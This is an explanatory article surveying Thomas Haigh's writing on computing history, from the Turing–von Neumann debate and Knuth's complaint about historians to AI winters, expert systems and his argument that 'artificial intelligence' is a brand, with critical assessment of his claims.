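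Engineering mattered more in Haigh's account. The success of computer projects in the late 1940s depended mainly on whether their builders could get a large, fast memory to work. J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, proposed storing data as pulses in tubes of mercury, and Freddie Williams at Manchester stored it on the face of a cathode ray tube. Designing a computer to store its programs electronically made sense only once such memories looked possible.

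Haigh accepts that von Neumann knew Turing's 1936 paper and was interested in the same mathematical questions. But he says "nothing" about the First Draft would have been different if Turing had never written that paper, except perhaps the notation for logic circuits, which von Neumann borrowed from two authors who had cited Turing.

Bill (2014), replying to Haigh on a historians' mailing list, doubted that the missing addresses and operation codes were so critical. He wrote that people who merely imagined mechanical flight did not invent the airplane, but everyone knew what flight was, whereas somebody had to define the equivalent for computers, and Turing did. CASTAC's *How influential was Alan Turing?* (2015), an essay on an anthropology blog, largely follows Haigh but notes that Turing's machine could also be said to store both its data and its instructions.

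Haigh's argument about design is the stronger one. The First Draft contains too much that is missing from Turing's paper to be a translation of that paper into electronics. It is harder to establish how much Turing influenced von Neumann's general thinking, because people don't cite everything that has influenced them. The answer "nothing" is a guess about a history that never happened, and it goes further than the evidence.

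The dispute continued in the same magazine. In 2017 *Turing's pre-war analog computers*, by the historian Leo Corry, returned to the "purported connection" between the universal machine and the first stored-program computers. Haigh and Mark Priestley wrote a sequel to the first column in January 2020. They wrote in its title that von Neumann thought the universal machine was "simple and neat" but that this didn't tell him how to design a computer. The sequel thus puts more weight on von Neumann's admiration for Turing but keeps the first column's conclusion.

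Haigh argues that Turing seems so central now because the founders of computer science used his work to help establish their field. In the early 1950s, computer science did not exist as a discipline and had no departments, journals or textbooks. To win respect in elite universities, it needed a body of theory that belonged neither to engineering nor to applied mathematics. Its founders assembled one from older fields, and Turing's paper was among the most important pieces. Haigh cites the historian Edgar Daylight, who traced Turing's rise to a few theorists of programming languages, including Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis. In 1965, the ACM decided to name its main award after Turing.

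This makes Turing a founder of computer science in retrospect, which is different from inventing the computer. Haigh thinks computer scientists confuse the two because they like to see theory as driving practice. Turing's machine left out the details of hardware, which made it useful to theorists but a poor guide to how people built computers. *The Imitation Game*, the 2014 film about Turing, simplifies the story much further. It shows him building a codebreaking machine alone with a screwdriver, and ends with the claim that "Turing Machines" are now called computers. The title of Haigh's January 2017 column on Colossus includes the phrase "a Bad Imitation of Turing".

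### Why did Donald Knuth cry?

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, is a widely admired computer scientist and a careful student of the field's history. On May 7, 2014, he gave a lecture at Stanford called "Let's Not Dumb Down the History of Computer Science" in response to a 2007 paper by the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly. He said he had wept while reading the paper and had struggled to finish it.

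Campbell-Kelly had sorted important works on the history of software, published from 1967 to 2004, into four types. Technical histories dominated until about 1990 and disappeared after 1997. He described this as progress toward broader questions, and was a little embarrassed by his own early technical work. Knuth considered the change a loss. He reads history to learn how people made discoveries, including their false starts, because that helps him understand ideas and teach them. In the abstract of his lecture, he complained that historians now wrote about funding and influence on Wall Street, and that "we only get a scorecard". He thought historians of mathematics had resisted the trend.

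When Ceruzzi asked the historians' mailing list about the lecture, Haigh first replied within hours. He doubted that there was a fixed supply of historians who had turned from substance to fluff. The historian Paul Edwards called the "scorecard" remark "downright offensive", but Chuck House, who had known Knuth for years, thought there was more than a little truth in the complaint. He recalled a seminar for more than a hundred computer science students at Carnegie Mellon, where only three had heard of Herbert Simon, one of the university's most famous researchers. Campbell-Kelly (2014), in *Knuth and the Spectrum of History*, described his own exchange with Knuth and weighed both sides.

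Haigh's full answer, "The Tears of Donald Knuth", appeared in January 2015. He argues that Knuth mistook the history of computing for the history of computer science. A book on the software industry, or on how insurance companies used computers, has a different subject from a history of algorithms and isn't a simplified version of one. Help desk staff and business analysts aren't computer scientists, even though they depend on what computer scientists produce.

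Haigh agrees with Knuth that there is far too little history of computer science itself. He attributes this to academic careers. A technical history takes years of expert work and might sell a few hundred copies, so its author needs a university salary. History departments hire people whose work interests other historians, and they had no jobs reserved for historians of computing. Computer science departments could hire historians of their subject, as some medical schools and mathematics departments do. Haigh knew of no American computer science department that had ever hired anyone with a historical doctorate, or given anyone tenure for work on the field's history. Campbell-Kelly had managed a similar career in England.

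Haigh had not surveyed every department and said only that he knew of no exceptions. Knuth had acknowledged near the end of his lecture that computer science offered no such careers, so the two men mainly disagreed about who was to blame for the shortage. Haigh's own ENIAC research also fits his explanation, since it was as technical as Knuth wanted but depended on charitable funding.

In *My CACM column on "The Tears of Donald Knuth"* (2015), a mailing-list discussion, fellow historian Janet Abbate pointed out that computer scientists in many subfields had never published an agreed set of major concepts for a historian to learn. Because the information was buried in technical papers, she expected that historians and computer scientists would have to work together. Haigh conceded in the same discussion that he had given too little weight to how hard it is for historians to write technical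 history. He mentioned the Princeton historian Michael Mahoney, whose papers on theoretical computer science were so challenging that their audience perhaps did not exist yet.

In February 2021, nearly seven years after Knuth's 2014 lecture, *Communications* published a shortened and heavily edited transcript of it as *Let's Not Dumb Down the History of Computer Science*. "Six years after the response, the original arrives", Haigh remarked. Because it was a transcript, it didn't develop a new reply to him. Knuth argued that historians of mathematics had accepted that they could not please everybody, while historians of other sciences imagined, or pretended, that any ordinary person could follow them. The editor's note quoted Haigh's conclusion that the kind of history Knuth wanted would flourish only if computer scientists were willing to "produce, reward, or commission it".

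Readers were still divided in a 2021 MetaFilter discussion of the article. One, who taught the history of mathematics and computing, insisted that historians were already writing technical history for scientists, but with much less money than computer science departments had. Another wondered how anyone could write such history about recent decades, when companies keep so many details secret. In February 2025, a member of an internet history mailing list quoted Knuth's complaint to support another member's concern about technical content. Carpenter (2025) replied in *Historiography vs history* that the list would need "some real historians" to be more than a store of facts.

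### "Digital" and "moonshot"

Two other columns are about words that make technology sound new or heroic. "We Have Never Been Digital" (September 2014) takes its title from *We Have Never Been Modern*, in which the French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that modern societies had not broken with the past as cleanly as they believed. Haigh raises the same doubt about the "digital" age. He later studied the word much more closely in his Siegen working papers.

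The January 2019 column, "OK Google, What's a Moonshot?", objects to Silicon Valley calling its ambitious projects moonshots. According to its subtitle, this "mocks Apollo", the government program that put people on the moon. The *Australian Financial Review* ran a shorter version on July 19, 2019, the day before the fiftieth anniversary of the landing, and accused Silicon Valley in the headline of hijacking the language of space. Haigh had already made a related point at the end of the email column, where he credited email, the internet and much else in modern computing to American government support from the 1950s to the 1970s. He thought it would be dangerous to pretend that the country needed only brilliant schoolboys and a supply of garages.

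## What does he say about the history of artificial intelligence?

Haigh planned two magazine columns on the history of artificial intelligence but wrote five, which ran from June 2023 to February 2025 and follow the field from 1955 to ChatGPT. He had studied artificial intelligence as a student at Manchester. In *AI History Project*, a page on his website, he explains that its history is hard to tell because the technologies, funders and research questions have changed so often since the 1950s that little connects them except the name.

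### A name for a summer workshop

In 1955 John McCarthy, a new assistant professor at Dartmouth College, wanted money for a research workshop the following summer. His proposal, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded, contains the first known use of "artificial intelligence". McCarthy later wrote that he chose the name partly to avoid cybernetics, a field that compared machines with living things, and its leading figure, Norbert Wiener.

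In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), Haigh argues that early AI researchers were more cautious than their predecessors about calling computers thinking machines. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) had applied the term to every digital computer, because its switches did the same job as neurons. This included a simple one that readers could build at home from two light bulbs, some relays and paper tape readers. AI researchers counted only harder tasks as thought. Herbert Simon told his students in early 1956 that he and Allen Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. He meant a program that proved theorems in logic by searching through possible steps and dropping the unpromising ones. On this view, a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it ran a payroll. Tasks such as chess and route planning therefore stopped counting as AI once ordinary programming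 could handle them.

AI developed alongside computer science. Four of the eleven men who received the Turing Award in its first decade worked on AI: McCarthy, Simon, Newell and Marvin Minsky. They founded the leading AI labs, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and those universities still have the three top-ranked American computer science programs. All four came to favor symbolic AI, which manipulates coded symbols by explicit rules. The rival approach, connectionism, trains networks of simulated neurons. Minsky had experimented with such networks before he and Seymour Papert published an influential book on the networks' limits in 1969.

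Haigh thinks early AI contributed most to computing through its by-products. McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp and invented garbage collection, which automatically frees memory that a program no longer needs. AI researchers also needed the biggest computers available, and McCarthy became an early advocate of timesharing, which let many people use one expensive machine at once.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

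An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply. Popular histories usually describe two, the first from about 1974 to 1980. In their account, researchers had promised far too much. Simon predicted in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in any job in an organization. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's Science Research Council against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence, and British support collapsed.

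American funding was vulnerable too. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It gave most of the money to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or firm promises of results. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research that was not directly related to military needs. Popular chronologies also list the agency's frustration with a speech program at Carnegie Mellon and its cuts to university AI research in 1973–74.

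Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that no such winter occurred. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

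He also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large body of printed English. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. They had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most accounts describe as a golden age.

Haigh draws on the historian Jon Agar, who showed that the council wanted the Lighthill report in order to justify withdrawing money from one controversial lab, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether an attack on a single lab caused a collapse in other countries. He suggests that the story of a general winter comes from the few places that ARPA had funded generously, because their researchers and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

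But membership measures interest in AI rather than funding, since a student could join SIGART for its news and research abstracts in the same year that a lab lost its grant. The ACM is an American society, so the figures are also a poor guide to Britain, where Lighthill's advice had its direct effect. Printed mentions of AI include attacks on it, and Haigh notes that critics were publishing whole books of these attacks. He describes his two data sources as a first step, and names student enrollments, conference attendance and the number of researchers as other things to count.

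He also concedes that people at the "highly visible sites" may have suffered. In *Conjoined Twins* he had already said that broken promises were making government funders reluctant to support some prominent projects by the early 1970s. According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, an AI-generated summary that a human reviewed, he described a funding "frost" at the elite labs in a January 2026 podcast interview and traced the idea of a 1970s winter to later accounts, especially by MIT insiders in the 1990s.

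The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Haigh has good evidence that the AI community grew quickly throughout the supposed winter, which counts against the claim that the whole field shrank. But he has no figures for total funding, and without them the claim in his title is too strong for Edinburgh, and perhaps for MIT and Stanford.

### The winter he accepts

Haigh has no doubt that the second winter happened. It began in the late 1980s after a boom in expert systems. An expert system applies rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow task. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialists, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialists when the program made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the approach, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

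The best-known expert system was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into factory instructions. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems mentioned XCON.

Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) how governments joined the boom. After Japan announced an ambitious "Fifth Generation" computing project, Feigenbaum warned that the United States would lose the computer industry as it had lost television manufacturing. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began a large program whose goals included self-driving military vehicles.

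At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, every startup folded and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. McDermott thought this outcome unlikely, but Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as described.

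Expert systems, which were meant to replace experts, failed as a business because companies had to hire new ones to maintain the rules as products and procedures changed. DEC, the great success story, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. Few other firms could afford that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research labs and reached the market through startups at about the same time. Ordinary companies could use relational databases, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses by selling them.

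This time interest fell along with the money. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. By 2010, printed mentions of artificial intelligence were less than a third as common as at their peak. Haigh adds that nobody received a Turing Award for AI between 1995 and 2010. This is weaker evidence, because nobody had received one between 1975 and 1994 either, a period that includes the whole expert-system boom. He also warns that the winter may have been mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

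### Neural networks under other names

*Between the Booms* (2024) covers the years when AI was out of fashion, a period Haigh finds more interesting than the boom. Universities kept teaching AI, and companies kept writing rule-based software but called it "business logic". Some researchers tried building insect-like robots and programs that "evolved" better solutions, while Judea Pearl rebuilt the field's theory of reasoning using probability.

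An IBM group working on speech recognition gave up trying to encode the rules of English. Their system instead used statistics to work out which word was likely to follow another, and they trained it on 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. IBM did not think of this work as artificial intelligence, although ARPA had classified its own speech research that way in the 1970s.

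Neural networks survived mostly outside computer science. A network with several layers can recognize more patterns than the simple kind that Minsky and Papert criticized, but it is harder to train. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to use a network's errors to adjust the connections in every layer. Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, and many other neural network specialists were engineers. They called their field pattern recognition or machine learning, and later deep learning. By 1996 their methods were reading handwritten digits on bank checks. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee, but few were interested.

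A year later AlexNet, a network built by Hinton and two students, easily won a major image recognition competition, and investors rushed in. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start. Haigh agrees that the name AI has always been fuzzy but points out that the methods dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s had nothing to do with statistics.

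### Why call AI a brand?

People in deep learning avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for years and then adopted it. Haigh finds this odd because the computer industry usually gives old ideas new names, as when "management information systems" replaced "electronic data processing". In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), the last of the five columns, he attributes the change to science fiction. He says everyone has seen an artificial intelligence in a film, whereas "large language model" sounds technical.

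Haigh's broader thesis, which he set out in a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, is that AI is a brand. Since 1955 the label has been applied to a changing set of technologies, linked more by the promises made for them than by shared techniques. The brand has helped sell research projects to government agencies, degree programs to students and startups to investors. Brands can also outlast the products they were first used to sell, as IBM's has. The term AI came to exclude neural networks, then later came to refer to little else.

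A brand can also make a small project look like a step toward a grand goal. Haigh argues that whether work counted as AI depended more on who did it and who paid for it than on what it was. A robotics team at the Stanford Research Institute published a route-finding method called A* in 1968, and it became a classic of AI. Edsger Dijkstra's earlier, closely related method did not, because he had no connection with the field.

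One slide is headed "Not Pejorative". Haigh studies the history of capitalism, where brands matter, and he says that all disciplines are brands in a sense, including the history of computing. AI differs, he says, because it is unusually vague about its methods and has changed them so completely. He is less neutral in the abstract of his Vienna talk, IWM's *Artificial Intelligence: The Brand That Wouldn't Die*, which calls AI an "overhyped intellectual brand" attached to a "rotating cast of technologies".

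The linguist Emily Bender takes a harsher version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the term was marketing even in McCarthy's proposal and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. But Haigh says AI was also a real discipline in the symbolic era, with its own courses, journals, conferences and textbooks, and that its members worked steadily on an accepted set of problems.

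That concession matters for the strongest objection to his thesis, that shared techniques or a shared goal hold AI together. Shared techniques did unite the field for about thirty years. Haigh reports that an Oxford course was still teaching in 2000 that search and knowledge representation turn up in every AI problem. But those methods have little in common with today's neural networks, so technique can't unite the field across all seventy years.

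A common goal is more plausible. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) organizes those decades around one question that the field has answered differently at different times: what kind of thing is intelligence, if a machine could have it? Another book, *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), presents the field as connected lines of research whose ideas change and recombine.

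McCarthy's proposal also supports the objection. Its goal was machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and its topics included "neuron nets", so today's neural networks fit the field as it was first proposed. Haigh can answer that the goal came and went too. By 1977 the leading textbook talked of making computers more useful, and ambitions for human-like machines had largely disappeared from such books. He can add that a goal doesn't explain why A* counted as AI and Dijkstra's method did not. People probably kept returning to the name because of the goal, but we need the idea of AI as a brand to explain who got to use it.

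### "Engines of bullshit"

The last column has the subtitle "From engines of logic to engines of bullshit?" "Engines of logic" comes from the title of Martin Davis's book on the mathematical origins of the computer. Haigh takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshitting as speaking confidently with no interest in whether one's statements are true. A liar, by contrast, knows the truth and chooses to disregard it.

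Haigh explains that a large language model produces text one word at a time by making plausible choices based on its training data. Where the data contain a strong pattern, as with the days of the week, the result is probably true. On less common questions, the model may invent facts that fit the general form of what it has read. The ChatGPT he describes, which appeared in 2022, did not search the web and had no database of facts. The AI brand made this worse, because people had learned from films to expect computers that were cold but accurate. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and when he asked it for copies of the decisions, it made those up too.

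Haigh also tested ChatGPT's reasoning with the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, and ChatGPT explained this well. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching would not help. In one, the host reveals the car, and in another, the contestant wants a goat. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. Haigh concluded that it was "just faking it", reproducing a famous answer without understanding the question. He doesn't say which version of ChatGPT he used or whether he repeated the prompts.

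Other results count against what Haigh says about reasoning. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs for Lean, a checking program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so fluent writing doesn't help. In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. Its problems are new each year, so a model can't solve them just by repeating a famous answer. But these results aren't evidence against his complaint about invented facts.

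Haigh's prediction was more cautious than his subtitle. He thought a technology so good at faking intelligence was unlikely to be the best basis for real intelligence, but he noted that chatbots were becoming front ends for other systems that worked by completely different methods.

### What he says about the boom and its risks

In the same column Haigh argued that investors were relying on faith that bigger models would reach human-level intelligence, rather than on proven savings. He expected them to lose out even if the technology succeeded, as investors in railroads and the early internet had.

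Haigh was scornful of warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. In 2023 hundreds of machine learning experts, many of them senior managers, signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Haigh called this "critihype", a word coined by the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, because it encouraged people to think that AI mattered more than anything else. He thinks such warnings sound plausible largely because of the AI brand, since people told that "large language models will kill us all" would ask how. This may explain why the public listens, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, and Haigh doesn't examine the technical arguments for them in the column.

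Haigh worries about AI because of its energy use, unreliable answers in search engines, and the power of a few very rich men with strange obsessions, "not because I expect to be murdered by a superintelligent machine". He ends by wondering whether he is really worried about AI or about Elon Musk.

He has given at least two long interviews since then. New Books Network lists a conversation with Vinsel on December 8, 2025, for the podcast *Peoples & Things*. The episode description refers to the "current Generative AI bubble", which is the podcast's phrase and not necessarily his. The January 2026 interview was for the *Intelligent Machines* episode *Welcome to the Pitt*. According to TWiT's summary, he warned that the language of artificial intelligence has always created expectations that it struggles to meet. According to the abstract for his November 2025 UWM talk in Milwaukee, *Artificial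 Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, no technology sold under the name had yet come close to human-like intelligence.

### The book

Haigh says he wrote a book on AI "somewhat accidentally". He had accepted an invitation to write about the historiography of AI for a special issue of *Social Studies of Science*. The issue's editors loved his essay, but the journal's own editor rejected it without sending it to reviewers. He turned the material into a short history for MIT Press's Essential Knowledge series, which had a limit of about 40,000 words. The press then decided that it did not want books with a strong point of view in that series, which gave him room to write a longer book.

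In November 2024 he was Senior Digital Humanism Fellow at the IWM, a research institute in Vienna. While there he taught a compressed graduate course to computer science students at the city's technical university, using a draft of the book as the main text. His slides for a workshop that year, *The History of AI*, list eight chapters, each with a case study of one system. The case studies run from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, an attempt at all-purpose reasoning, to ChatGPT. In a January 2025 mailing-list message, *History of artificial intelligence*, he gave the book's length as about 50,000 words and said it would deal almost entirely with AI before the recent boom.

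The title of Haigh's forthcoming book on the history of artificial intelligence has changed several times. An earlier version of his publications page listed it as *The Brand That Wouldn't Die: An Honest History of Artificial Intelligence*, due in 2026. The current page drops "Honest" from the working title and gives the publication date as 2027.
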